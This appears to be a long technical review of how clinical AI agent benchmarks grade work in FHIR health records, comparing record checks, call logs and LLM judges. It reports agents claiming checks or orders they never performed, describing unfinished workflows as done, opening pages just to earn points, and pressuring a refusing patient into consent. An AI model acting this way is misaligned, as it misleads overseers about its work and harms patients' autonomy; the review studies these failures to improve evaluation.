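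Liu and colleagues found few outright wrong conclusions from either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Most reasoning failures were incomplete answers that left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by saying a patient was not taking a type of acid-reducing drug when the chart listed one. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls on the tasks where it beat Opus 4.6, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its deeper search of the record explains part of its lead. More searching is not enough by itself, since Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5 but passed only 17% of the tasks.

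Across all models, clinical reasoning made up 50.4% of the failed checkpoints, action execution 18.8%, documentation 18.4% and data retrieval 12.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck, but these shares also depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning and one tests each of the other skills. If the other tasks have a similar mix, a model equally likely to fail every type would produce a split of about 50%, 17%, 17% and 17%, close to the observed one. Showing that reasoning is harder would require the failure rate for each type.

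The low scores also cannot be attributed to stored orders. On their corrected version of MedAgentBench, Mantravadi and colleagues measured 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's score on PhysicianBench is 72 percentage points lower, but the two benchmarks differ in almost every respect, including task length, tools, the use of LLM judges and the number of things an agent must get right at once. Neither study ran the same tasks with and without stored orders, which would have isolated their effect.

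### FHIR-AgentEval

Three months before PhysicianBench, *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) described a FHIR benchmark that also checks the record after a run. It has 43 tasks in appointment management and genetic testing. The agent sends requests to a real FHIR server that the harness can reset. For each task, hand-written code then checks both the agent's answer and the resulting state of the server, without an LLM judge.

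Checking both the stored booking and what the agent tells the user catches errors that either check alone would miss. An agent could book the right appointment but tell the user the wrong time, or give the right time for an appointment it never booked. Scheduling also suits an environment that keeps its state, because earlier bookings can affect whether a later one is possible.

Mokssit and colleagues used the environment to test whether agents do better when they can look up the FHIR specification during a task or use long-term memory from earlier practice. They compared five configurations of these two aids, with some memories coming from practice with the specification and others from practice without it. Memory improved task success in all four experimental settings. It also reduced what they call strategic failures, such as picking the wrong tool or confusing resource types. On tasks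 the agent had not practised, the best memory configuration improved success by 9.1% over the baseline.

That is a modest gain on a small benchmark. If the figure means percentage points, it would amount to about four tasks across the full set of 43, and fewer across the unpractised tasks alone. Chen and colleagues also found that notes on past failures raised the score on MedAgentBench. But an agent can learn the wrong method if its practice feedback comes from a request check. On the heparin task, an agent that wrote a memory from the grader's feedback would learn to POST a cancelled order. If the grader checked the state of the older order instead, the agent would have a reason to look for a different method.

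According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, FHIR-AgentEval runs each task three times but compares only whether the runs succeeded, not whether the agent placed the same order each time. PhysicianBench has the same limitation. Both benchmarks keep the information needed to compare orders, so the limitation is a scoring choice, not a result of storing the orders.

### The case for not storing writes

The strongest reason to leave orders out of the record is that training is faster without them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same tasks many times, and a grader's scores determine how the model is adjusted. Mantravadi and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way on 401 tasks, with four attempts at each. Their environment keeps no server state, so the same query always returns the same response, and an episode takes less than a second.

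Jiang and colleagues gave a startup time of 90 seconds for MedAgentBench's server. One pass through the training tasks takes 1,604 attempts, so restarting the server after each one would add about 40 hours if the attempts ran one after another, compared with less than half an hour for the episodes themselves. Running many servers in parallel would cut the waiting time but need more hardware.

Mantravadi and colleagues also want identical episodes because the training method compares several attempts at one task and reinforces the better ones. If an order from the first attempt stayed in the chart, the second attempt would face a different patient, and comparing their scores would reveal little about the agent's choices. This is a good argument against sharing a record between attempts, but a weaker one against storing orders within an attempt. PhysicianBench starts every attempt from the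 same chart, and its server responds to the same sequence of calls in the same way, so a search that returns something new after an order is still reproducible.

*HealthCraft* (2026) shows that a training environment can be built around a persistent record. It simulates an emergency department and stores its FHIR record in a database of 3,987 entries, including patients, beds, staff and supplies. The environment fills the database using a fixed random seed, so it can start from the same state every time. It also requires entries to be consistent with each other. For instance, every visit must belong to an existing patient, and the number of occupied beds has to add up.

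If the training environment accepts every readable order without storing it, the agent never practises recovering from a rejection or checking that an order arrived. A bad payload can lower the final score, but that score comes after the episode ends, when the agent can no longer repair the order.

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a compromise that takes less work for benchmarks. A rejected order changes nothing in the chart, so the harness could pass rejections back to the agent without a reset. The harness would still have to send each order to find out whether the server accepts it, and then clean up the accepted ones. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the two addresses, they deleted the referral that the server had created by hand.

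A harness could automate the same step, because the server returns the identifier of every new entry. Under HL7's rules, a deleted entry no longer appears in searches, but a server may refuse to delete an entry that another entry refers to, so the harness might have to delete an appointment before its referral. Updates are harder to undo than new orders. To reverse a change to `h1`, the harness would need a copy of the original to write back. The tasks in MedAgentBench only add entries, so deletion would probably be enough, and the orders could stay in the record until the grader had queried it.

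## Can a grader tell whether a safety check was really performed?

In the antibiotic example, the agent wrote "Allergies reviewed, none relevant" without opening the allergy list, and only the log check failed the run. If the agent does send a GET for AllergyIntolerance before it orders the amoxicillin, the log check passes, but the agent may still have searched for the wrong patient, received only part of the list, or ignored it.

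### Six claims behind one sentence

"Allergies reviewed" can stand for any of six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What can establish it | How the agent could still be careless |
|---|---|---|
| The agent said it checked | A reading of the note or final answer, by code or an LLM judge | It never searched for allergies |
| It sent the query | A log check for a GET of AllergyIntolerance | It searched for another patient |
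| The query was the right one | A log check of the search terms | It received only the first page of results |
| The result was complete | A log check of the response, compared with the chart | It ignored the list |
| The agent used the result | No direct test, though cited records and changed charts give evidence | It noted the allergy and ordered amoxicillin anyway |
| The order would have differed if the result had | A second run on a chart with a different allergy | It switched to another penicillin |

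A request check or state check can find the sentence if the agent put it in the order's `note` field. On a single chart, neither check can establish anything further down the table, because reading the record changes neither the payload nor the record.

The search terms matter because FHIR searches accept filters. `GET /AllergyIntolerance?patient=1042` is a request for every allergy on patient 1042's list. If the agent adds the code for latex, the server leaves out a penicillin allergy and still returns a valid response. A log check that matches only the word "AllergyIntolerance" would accept that search.

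Even the right query can give the agent an incomplete result. Servers split long results into pages, and a harness may cut them further. In PhysicianBench, the harness shortens any response over 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search, so a grader has to check the text the agent received, not what the server sent. In the adrenal insufficiency run that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the agent's first search for diagnoses had a limit of 20 and returned exactly 20 entries, while a later one with a limit of 50 returned 47. After the first search alone, the agent could not have ruled out a diagnosis that was missing from the results.

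The sequence of calls in the log can also be misleading. PhysicianBench lets a model send several tool calls in one turn, and the harness runs them one after another. If an agent sent an allergy search and then an amoxicillin order in the same turn, the log would list the search (GET) before the order (POST), even though the agent chose the drug before seeing the search results. A sound log check would require the agent to have received the results in a turn before the one in which it placed the order.

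A grader cannot tell from any log whether the agent used the result of a safety check. The agent may mention a patient's allergy in its visible reasoning, but that is only the agent's own account of its work.

### Benchmarks without an allergy search

Neither MedAgentBench nor PhysicianBench lists a tool for searching AllergyIntolerance, so neither can grade an allergy lookup by whether the agent queried that resource. A MedAgentBench agent could still write the GET request itself, because the harness forwards every GET to the server. But Ghafouri deleted the lookups from correct runs and found that the original grader ignores them. PhysicianBench limits the agent to the tools provided, whose nine searches cover demographics, diagnoses, lab results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, clinical notes and service requests.

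An allergy can still appear elsewhere in the chart. The patient with adrenal insufficiency is allergic to NSAIDs (painkillers such as ibuprofen), and her chart lists the allergy as a Condition, the record type for diagnoses. A grader could therefore accept a search for Conditions as the allergy lookup, but this would be weak evidence of a safety check because almost any agent searches Conditions for other reasons. In this run, the agent was looking for the cause of the patient's adrenal problem.

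PhysicianBench has checkpoints for data retrieval, but Liu and colleagues' published descriptions do not make clear whether those checkpoints use the call log. The project page describes the method for retrieval as "trajectory analysis", which suggests a log check. But the same page labels the retrieval checkpoint in the adrenal task "hybrid", the type of grader that reads the agent's text. The agent's written output clearly affects the grade, because the agent in the adrenal run failed that checkpoint over a code it had fetched but not written down.

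For some facts, an agent's output is good evidence that it looked them up. An agent that reports a renin level of 16.0 has almost certainly read the lab result, because it could hardly have guessed the number. But an agent can write "no relevant allergies" without checking the record, and the statement will be true of many patients. Safety checks usually find nothing, and that is when the output is the weakest evidence that the agent looked.

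### Scoring the look-up as a separate step

Two other benchmarks give credit for gathering information as well as for acting. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 135 office tasks, such as asking an insurer to authorize a treatment. The agents click and type in four simulated websites (a health record, two insurers' portals and a fax service) instead of sending FHIR requests. Of the 1,698 scored subtasks, 419 test whether the agent opened the right pages and retrieved facts such as diagnoses or coverage details.

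Code grades 1,177 of the subtasks by querying the websites' state, and an LLM judge grades the 521 that depend on free text. A state query can detect a look-up only if the website records which pages the agent opened, so the simulated sites presumably keep an access log.

Agents did much better on the look-ups than on the decisions that depend on them:

| Agent | Look-ups passed | Clinical reasoning passed | Whole tasks passed |
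|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own computer-use system | 96.5% | 61.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own computer-use system | 96.1% | 77.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared harness | 90.2% | 55.1% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, shared harness | 87.7% | 39.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4, shared harness | 83.0% | 22.3% | 5.9% |

The look-up scores are also hard to interpret because the instructions reveal part of the grading. In the main experiments, agents received general guidance on using the websites. The sample guidance that Bedi and colleagues print for authorization requests lists five tabs in the health record. It describes all five as evaluated but marks only four "[EVALUATED]". An agent may therefore open a tab because doing so earns a point.

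This invites empty compliance, where the agent performs the visible part of a check but doesn't use what it finds. Other subtasks limit the problem, since an agent that opens the diagnoses tab and ignores the codes can't fill in the insurer's form correctly. But a score of 96% for look-ups made from a list is weak evidence that the agent would make them without one. Bedi and colleagues found that scores fell when they removed the guidance, but measuring how much the look-ups depended on the list would require that comparison for the look-ups alone.

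A more detailed prompt also warns the agent that it will score zero on any marked step it skips, even if the outcome is correct. Bedi and colleagues used this prompt only to confirm that the tasks were feasible and to produce training examples, not for their reported benchmark scores. They then trained the open model Qwen 3.5 on examples from 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35 without the detailed prompt. It passed 40%, 23 percentage points more than before training. Some of that gain could come from a learned habit of opening the pages that earn points.

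Newer models have higher scores, but under different conditions. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, shows Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completing 51.9% of whole tasks. Anthropic ran both on its own version of the benchmark, with instruction files for each website, and says the results are not directly comparable with the published ones. Conditions can change scores a great deal. In Bedi and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 51.9% when it received each page as structured text, but only 14.8% when it received screenshots in the same harness.

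*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) covers checks that take place in conversation. A simulated patient asks for something, such as an appointment, and the agent has 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, telehealth and the patient's profile. A panel of LLM judges scores the conversation against 102 criteria, with separate criteria for triage (working out how urgent the problem is) and the accuracy of the tool calls.

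In one hypothetical example, two agents receive the same request. One books the appointment correctly without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks, finds a risk of a drug interaction, and sends the patient to an urgent telehealth visit. Both make valid tool calls and earn the same score for workflow accuracy. The agent that skipped the assessment scores low on safety and triage, but a state check of its booking would show no error.

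Across ten models and 1,200 scenarios, pass rates varied most on triage, from 32% to 88%. The weakest models also often claimed to have taken actions they had not taken. LLM judges made these assessments, and they agreed with clinicians in 79–93% of cases when adjacent scores were counted as agreement.

### Changing one fact in the chart

A grader can test whether the agent used the result of a safety check by running the agent on two charts that differ in one fact. For example, one copy of patient 1042's chart could list a latex allergy and the other a penicillin allergy. If the task requires amoxicillin unless the patient is allergic to it, the agent should order amoxicillin on the latex chart and something else on the penicillin chart.

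An agent that never learns about the allergy can't tell the charts apart. If it orders amoxicillin with probability *p*, it does so on both, so it is right on the latex chart with probability *p* and on the penicillin chart with probability 1 − *p*. In two independent runs, the chance of getting both right is

*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/4.

An agent that always orders amoxicillin passes every run with the latex-allergy chart, and one that always avoids penicillins passes every run with the penicillin-allergy chart, but neither ever passes the pair. An agent that reads the allergy list and then ignores it passes the log check on both charts but is no more likely to pass the pair than one that never reads it.

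The test also works wherever the allergy appears, because the order still changes if the agent finds it in a list of Conditions or in a doctor's note. However, each chart must be internally consistent, since a note that still mentions penicillin would invalidate the latex copy.

A pair of runs measures how the agent tends to behave, not what it did in either run. An agent that checks allergies half the time will sometimes pass both runs. A grader still needs the log to judge a particular order.

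Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, built a large benchmark on this principle. It has 18,000 tasks from 225 synthetic patients, and the agent only answers questions about charts. It places no orders. Each question comes with several versions of the same chart. For example, if the question is whether the patient received a certain vaccine at the last completed visit, the versions are:

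| What the chart contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A vaccination marked "completed" | Supported |
| A vaccination marked "not-done" | Refuted |
| No relevant entry | Insufficient evidence |
| One entry of each kind | Conflicting evidence |

An agent that ignores the chart and always gives the same answer is right on one version in four. The questions cover diagnoses, vaccinations and lab results but not allergies, though the same design would work for them too.

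Small mistakes can invalidate such a comparison. Cuturrufo and colleagues deliberately introduced faults, such as a changed question or an altered unrelated record. A test of each task on its own accepted every version, because each was still a valid task. A test across the whole set of charts rejected all 192 faulty sets.

### Cited records and complete searches

The agent in PatientFlowSynth must also name the records that justify its answer. The strictest score requires every cited record to have appeared in the agent's search results. The cited records must also exactly match an accepted set of evidence, so the scorer rejects an agent that cites the whole chart.

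Citations don't work for claims of absence, because there may be no record to cite. In one constructed case, the answer "insufficient evidence" passed a looser test by citing an unrelated lab result. That test repeats the search on only the cited records, so it found no relevant evidence and accepted the answer. The strict score therefore also requires a complete search. At least one search response must have shown the agent every matching entry for the right patient, code, date and visit.

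The search requirement removed many apparent successes. In the main experiment, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna each task twice, once with a hint about how FHIR marks a completed visit and once without. Without the hint, 52.6% of runs had the right answer and sufficient citations, but only 40.8% also had the required search. With the hint, the figures were 69.9% and 51.3%. An agent that wrote "none relevant" after reading one page of allergies would also fail because it hadn't completed the required search.

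Some of these failures occurred because the scorer compares each search with a reference search and can reject a different query for the same information. When Cuturrufo and colleagues accepted queries that they had verified as equivalent, 1,301 failed runs across their main and repeat experiments became successes. A log check for the allergy list would have the same problem, since it must reject a search limited to latex but accept harmless variations.

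The main experiment also shows how a failed search can produce a correct answer. The FHIR code for a completed visit is "finished", so agents that searched for "completed" visits could miss the one they needed. When the hint gave agents the right code, strict success rose from 40.7% to 51.3%, but the share of correct answers fell from 49.2% to 29.3% on charts where the correct answer was "insufficient evidence".

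The hint may have turned some right answers wrong by helping the agent find the visit. According to the search logs, the agent found the visit in 661 of those 900 runs without the hint and in all 900 with it. An agent that can't find the visit has no evidence, so it answers "insufficient evidence" and happens to be right. When the agent did find the visit, it had to interpret what was there, and it often did so wrongly. Of the 226 answers that changed from right to wrong, 170 came from runs where the hint had helped the agent find the visit. This is an association, since the hint could have affected the answers in other ways.

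The "none relevant" answer for the latex patient has the same weakness. If a search fails for technical reasons, it returns no allergies and the agent reports none. That report will be acceptable for most patients, so a grader that scores only the answer will count the failed search as a successful check.

Cuturrufo and colleagues separated searching from interpretation more sharply in a further experiment, using edited charts from 74 real, de-identified patients. They told the agents exactly which searches and citations the scorer required, and the agents complied in 1,775 of 1,776 cases. Yet without the benchmark's rules for reading status fields, GPT-5.6 Luna and its sister model Terra gave the expected answer on only 1 of 296 charts with missing evidence. With the rules, they gave it on all 296. The low figure shows that agents can perform a required search almost every time and still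 reach almost no correct conclusions. It does not measure clinical skill, because the benchmark's rules are partly conventions that a model could not have guessed.

### Evidence that agents saw and did not act on

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Acting*, remove the need to search the record. Their benchmark, WARD, follows 40 real patients through 95 hospital stays and stops at 240 points where a clinician had a decision to make. In the main part of the benchmark, the model receives the whole record up to that point. It has to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions.

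Ding and colleagues score each part with F1, which combines the share of expected items the model found with the share of its own items that were correct. Across 12 models, the median F1 was 48.4% for evidence, 17.7% for the patient's state and 11.8% for the next actions. Models that were better at finding evidence were not reliably better at acting on it. GPT-5.1 scored 63.2% for evidence and 13.8% for actions, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 45.3% for evidence and 25.0% for actions, the highest action score of any model.

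WARD also measures how often a model recognized evidence without making the linked change in its assessment or plan. Ding and colleagues call this "linked-evidence nonresponse", and it ranged from 74% to 91% across the models. In the antibiotic task, an agent would show this if it listed the penicillin allergy as relevant but left amoxicillin in its plan.

The low absolute scores are partly due to how hard the reference is to match. Three physicians completed 50 of the decision points under the same conditions, and their average for next actions was 19.2 percentage points above the models'. If the models averaged about 12% on those decisions, as they did overall, the physicians scored only about 31%. A response can differ from the reference without being bad, so the nonresponse rates probably overstate how often a model neglected something important. The gap between physicians and models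 grew from 9.7 points for the use of evidence to 13.4 for the patient's state and 19.2 for next actions, which supports the claim that the models struggle mainly after they have found the evidence.

Logs from a radiology study support the same conclusion. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six agents simulated paperwork tasks, such as recording whether a doctor had been told about an urgent scan result. In some cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a letter from another hospital named the wrong side of the body.

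Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that ended in a serious error (135 of 162) and 83% of those that did not (507 of 612). Checking the logs for whether an agent opened that document would therefore not have helped identify which runs went wrong. In the runs with errors, 58% of the false written statements cited the document, so the agents had mostly read it and believed it.

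### Requiring an event behind the claim

Eminovic and colleagues also tested a way to keep unsupported claims out of the record. They checked each proposed entry against eleven fixed rules. If the agent wrote that someone had communicated a finding, performed a scan or assessed a follow-up question, the record had to contain a matching event for the same case. Any cited documents had to exist, be current and belong to the right patient and examination.

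In one run, a CT scan showed a blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had documented telling the referring doctor. An X-ray report in the chart from the day before said that a different finding had been communicated by telephone. The agent correctly recorded that nobody had communicated the clot, but its summary of the CT also listed the X-ray finding as communicated, so a reader could have concluded that the doctor already knew about the CT. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

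A similar rule for the antibiotic order would reject "Allergies reviewed" unless the record contained evidence of a review. The rule would work only if the agent could not create that evidence itself. The radiology agents had no tool for adding the events that the rules checked for, but the antibiotic agent wrote the order's `note` field and could put anything in it.

The share of runs with a serious error was 19.4% without the rules and 16.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. It fell to 13.2% when an LLM also reviewed each entry. The rules could check whether a cited letter existed and was current, but not whether it named the correct side of the body. After a rule correctly blocked an entry, the agent sometimes complied by deleting the claim that had triggered the rule, then resubmitted the misleading content.

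Of the rules' 196 blocks, 125 were unnecessary, and about half of those came from a rule that rejected any status claim without a defined test. An allergy rule could also block legitimate work if it rejected a review that the agent had carried out through the clinical notes.

### What audit records could add

Two FHIR resources could hold evidence of a look-up inside the record. An AuditEvent records that a person or program accessed or changed data, and can include the text of a search. A Provenance entry records where a resource came from, including who created it and which other entries they used.

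Suppose the FHIR server writes an AuditEvent for every search, and the agent has no permission to create or change these entries. A grader could then query the record after the run and find that the agent searched patient 1042's allergies a minute before it placed the order. This would show that the agent sent the query with the right search terms. An AuditEvent would not normally contain the response, so the grader would have to repeat the search on the same chart to see what the agent should have received. The grader still could not detect whether the harness had shortened the results before passing them to the agent.

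Provenance could link the order to the allergy entry that supported it. If the agent writes the link, it is only a more structured form of "Allergies reviewed", but a program can compare it with the AuditEvents and reject an order that cites an entry no search returned. This is the test *C* ⊆ *O* from PatientFlowSynth, and in principle a hospital could apply it to its own records without a benchmark's call log. Cuturrufo and colleagues instead use Provenance to document each edit they made to a chart.

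An empty allergy list is the hardest case for this method because Provenance has no allergy entry to reference. If the chart explicitly records "no known allergy", the agent can cite that entry. Otherwise, the best evidence in the record is the AuditEvent for a complete search that returned no results.

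## What do record checks catch that a reader of the transcript misses?

Unlike a look-up, an order adds an entry to the record, so if an agent's note mentions a referral that the agent never placed, a query for that referral returns nothing. Someone who reads only the note can't tell, because "refer to cardiology" looks the same whether or not the agent placed the referral. A reader with the full transcript, whether a clinician or an LLM judge, has the evidence but must notice that a call is missing.

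### Orders that exist only in the note

Liu and colleagues use the term "output gap" for this fault, in which the note names the right order but the record has no matching entry. They sorted the failed PhysicianBench checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by cause, and output gaps were the main cause of action failures in both models. Across all 12 models, action checkpoints made up 14% to 21% of the failures, with little difference between weak and strong models. They conclude that the difficulty of turning a decision into an order is largely independent of a model's ability. But GPT-5.5 had fewer failures of every type than Opus 4.6, so the number of action failures can fall even if their share stays about the same.

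Opus 4.6's adrenal insufficiency run has an output gap. The patient, a 69-year-old woman who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace missing cortisol, had written to the clinic about fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and a poor appetite. The agent, acting as her endocrinologist, had to find the cause of her condition, judge whether her dose was adequate, and save a management plan to a text file.

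The treatment depends on the cause. In primary adrenal insufficiency, the adrenal glands themselves fail, and patients usually need fludrocortisone to replace aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure. In the secondary form, the glands don't get the signal to make cortisol but still make aldosterone.

The agent fetched the patient's diagnoses, drugs, lab results and vital signs, and searched for several diagnosis codes without finding a match. It then opened a telephone note that described her condition as secondary, diagnosed in 2019. The agent called the note "very informative" but, after more searches, wrote a plan for primary disease. The evidence it listed was a raised renin level, a low-normal sodium, a high-normal potassium and an underactive thyroid. It had also retrieved an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which counts against primary disease because failing adrenal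 glands usually make too little aldosterone.

The agent's plan raised the patient's hydrocortisone to 20 mg a day, added fludrocortisone and mentioned cardiology. Liu and colleagues write that the agent named an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered it, and the code grader failed that checkpoint. However, the plan they print advised a referral only if her blood pressure was still poorly controlled after four to six weeks, so there was no referral to place yet. The agent still failed to do what the checkpoint required, but it may have misjudged the urgency rather than forgotten an order, and a query that finds no referral doesn't show which happened.

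### Omission or false statement?

An output gap is an omission, which doesn't have to involve a false claim. "Refer to cardiology" is a plan, while "cardiology referral placed" is a claim about the record. An agent might treat the plan as the whole task and stop there, especially when the instruction asks for a text file. Liu and colleagues' published analysis doesn't separate plans from claims, so it can't show how often agents made false statements, and it contains no evidence about intent.

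*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of both kinds. The benchmark, also written CHI-Bench, simulates 20 healthcare apps in which agents request treatment approvals from insurers, review such requests for an insurer, or enrol patients in support programmes. In one run, Grok 4.3 had to request approval for a shoulder operation. It gathered the evidence but left 16 required fields blank, although it had the information to fill them in. It then recommended next steps and stopped, without submitting the request or claiming to have done so.

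In another run, the same model had to take an insurer's review of a cataract operation from triage to a decision. It made no tool calls but described the routing, the nurse's review and the doctor's sign-off as if they had happened. In a third run, the server repeatedly rejected Grok 4.3's entries because of their date format. The model eventually reported that it had finished the assessment and care plan and closed the case, although the server had accepted none of this.

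Someone who read only the closing message could think the agent had finished the work in either of the last two runs. Querying the status of the case reveals both faults, and the grader doesn't have to decide why the agent wrote what it did. Grok 4.3 was among the weakest models in the study, so these runs illustrate the faults but don't show how common they are in stronger models.

Chen, Metelski and colleagues also classified all 5,886 failed runs. They attributed 1,373 to a required step that the agent didn't complete and 48 to hallucination, which covers statements that contradict the agent's input or have no support in it. Incomplete steps therefore seem far more common than hallucinations, but 48 is probably too low. They counted no hallucinations on the insurer's side, which includes the cataract run, even though their commentary says the model hallucinated that entire workflow.

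### Plans that scribes record as done

Deployed AI scribes place no orders, but they make a related error when they record a proposal as something that has already happened. *One note in three* ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes in 2026, most of them in August, and collected 565 notes. A language model searched every note for errors in 12 passes. Two models from different families then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third settled any disagreement. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of these.

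In two clusters of these findings, the notes recorded plans as already done. One cluster has 32 findings about investigations, and the other has 14 about prescriptions or orders. In one consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. Under the severity rubric, 44 of the 46 findings are critical, meaning the error could plausibly change clinical action or safety. But the clusters come from only 11 and 4 consultations respectively, and several passes could report the same error. The researchers estimate that all 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

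The panel rarely upheld this type of finding. One pass looked specifically for plans or possibilities written as done or definite, and the panel upheld 25 of its 552 candidates (4.5%), compared with 32.2% for wrong doses and other measured values. (The two clusters hold more than 25 findings because other passes reported the same kind of error.)

The other 527 candidates were not necessarily false alarms. The panel was told to refute a candidate whenever it could defensibly do so, and the firmness of a spoken plan is easy to dispute. When one of the panel's models re-reviewed 1,295 candidates of all types, it upheld 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. In small samples of the surviving findings, a physician author agreed with 20 of 21 and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12.

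Checking the hospital's record could settle many of these disputes. If a note lists two prescriptions as issued, a query shows whether the record contains two, one or none. This comparison wasn't possible in the census, because the scribes worked without a patient record and the panel had only the conversation and the note.

### Planting errors in correct runs

These examples don't show how often a reader misses an error. In November 2026, Ghafouri measured this by giving LLM judges the same MedAgentBench runs with planted errors that were used to test the original grader. Six open models separately judged 193 correct runs (137 by agents and 56 scripted) and 416 copies with one error each. The judges were two sizes each of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, the medically trained version of Gemma.

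A judge that flags every run catches every error but is useless. Ghafouri therefore used a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty copies flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. These are the averages for judges told to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
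|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the server's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

No judge, however capable, could do better than 0 in the first cell, because the original and the copy look identical to judges when the error isn't in what they read. Adding the server's responses helped a lot because judges could compare them with the agent's report. Adding the agent's own reasoning didn't help overall and made judges worse at detecting misreported values.

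Two programs checked the same copies. The benchmark's original grader rejected 91% of them, missing only the deleted lab look-ups. Ghafouri also wrote a step checker, which has no reference answers but applies fixed rules to the calls and the chart. It checks, for example, whether the agent fetched a required lab result and sent every order it claimed to have sent. The table compares the step checker with judges who saw the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning.

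| Planted error | Copies | Step checker | Average judge | Majority of the six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order placed or left out against the lab result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required look-up deleted | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the chart | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
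| Required order deleted but still reported as done | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The deleted orders most closely match an output gap. The average judge missed a fifth of them even though it had every call and response, while both programs caught them all. PhysicianBench runs are much longer than these, so a missing order is probably harder to notice there.

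Judges were generally better at spotting a wrong patient, dose or unit than a missing step, the opposite of what Ghafouri had expected. *One note in three* reports a similar pattern from a companion study of scribe notes. LLM judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact (0.5 is chance).

The judges had the most trouble with misreported values. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the chart but apparently didn't treat this as a problem. Medical training didn't make MedGemma more reliable than the other judges. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses and the others missed none, although nine cases are too few for a precise rate.

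Judges given the full transcript also flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs, depending on the model. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would point to actual errors. The programs flagged none of the correct runs, but only because Ghafouri had chosen runs that both programs passed.

The step checker's perfect scores also reflect its design, because it detects only the errors its rules cover. It had no effective test for wrong codes and missed all 60 of them. The judges noticed most of these without a special rule, and the original grader rejected them because someone had written down the expected code in advance. The methods therefore complement each other. The step checker, a majority of the judges, or both flagged 97% of the planted errors without using the reference answers.

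### What only a reader catches

In the adrenal insufficiency run, the agent could have passed the referral checkpoint by placing the order, even though it was treating the patient for the wrong disease. The cardiology referral in the record would have been correct, and someone would still have had to compare the diagnosis in the plan with the telephone note to find the error. Someone also has to read the text file to find the advice to start fludrocortisone, because it appears nowhere else.

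A stored entry can also be accurate even though the agent obtained it in the wrong way. In χ-Bench's care-management tasks, the agent phones a simulated patient and offers a place in a support programme. It must record consent before it can start a health assessment, and the record check looks for that entry. In one run, GPT-5.4 called a man with kidney failure and diabetes, who declined because "every program adds paperwork". The agent kept changing the offer until he agreed, then recorded his consent.

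The consent entry in the chart was true, because the patient did say yes. But the agent's handbook treats a first clear refusal as final, apart from limited factual clarification. Chen, Metelski and colleagues found 337 failed runs in which the agent obtained consent by pressuring a patient who had refused. A record check can confirm that the chart contains consent, but detecting the pressure requires reading the conversation.

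In the care-management tasks, the handbook tells the agent to close the case after a clear refusal, but a run passes only if the patient explicitly agrees to enrol. An agent that respects the refusal therefore fails, as does one that wears the patient down. The patient starts by refusing in 15 of the 25 tasks.

### Requiring both to pass

χ-Bench applies a record check and an LLM judge to the same run. If *D* is 1 when the record check passes and *J* is 1 when the judge passes, the result is

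*R* = *D* × *J*.

The record check covers the case's final status, the required fields and letters, and any changes the agent made outside its assigned case. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, uses the stored records and conversations to assess whether the agent's reasoning follows the relevant policy and whether the evidence supports the decision. An agent that correctly denies an insurance request for the wrong reason could pass the record check but should fail the judge's assessment.

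The two gave the same verdict on 65.6% of the 5,012 runs that both assessed. When the record check failed a run, the judge agreed 90.3% of the time. Since 864 runs passed both, these figures imply roughly the following split:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Record check passed | 864 | about 1,460 |
| Record check failed | about 260 | about 2,420 |

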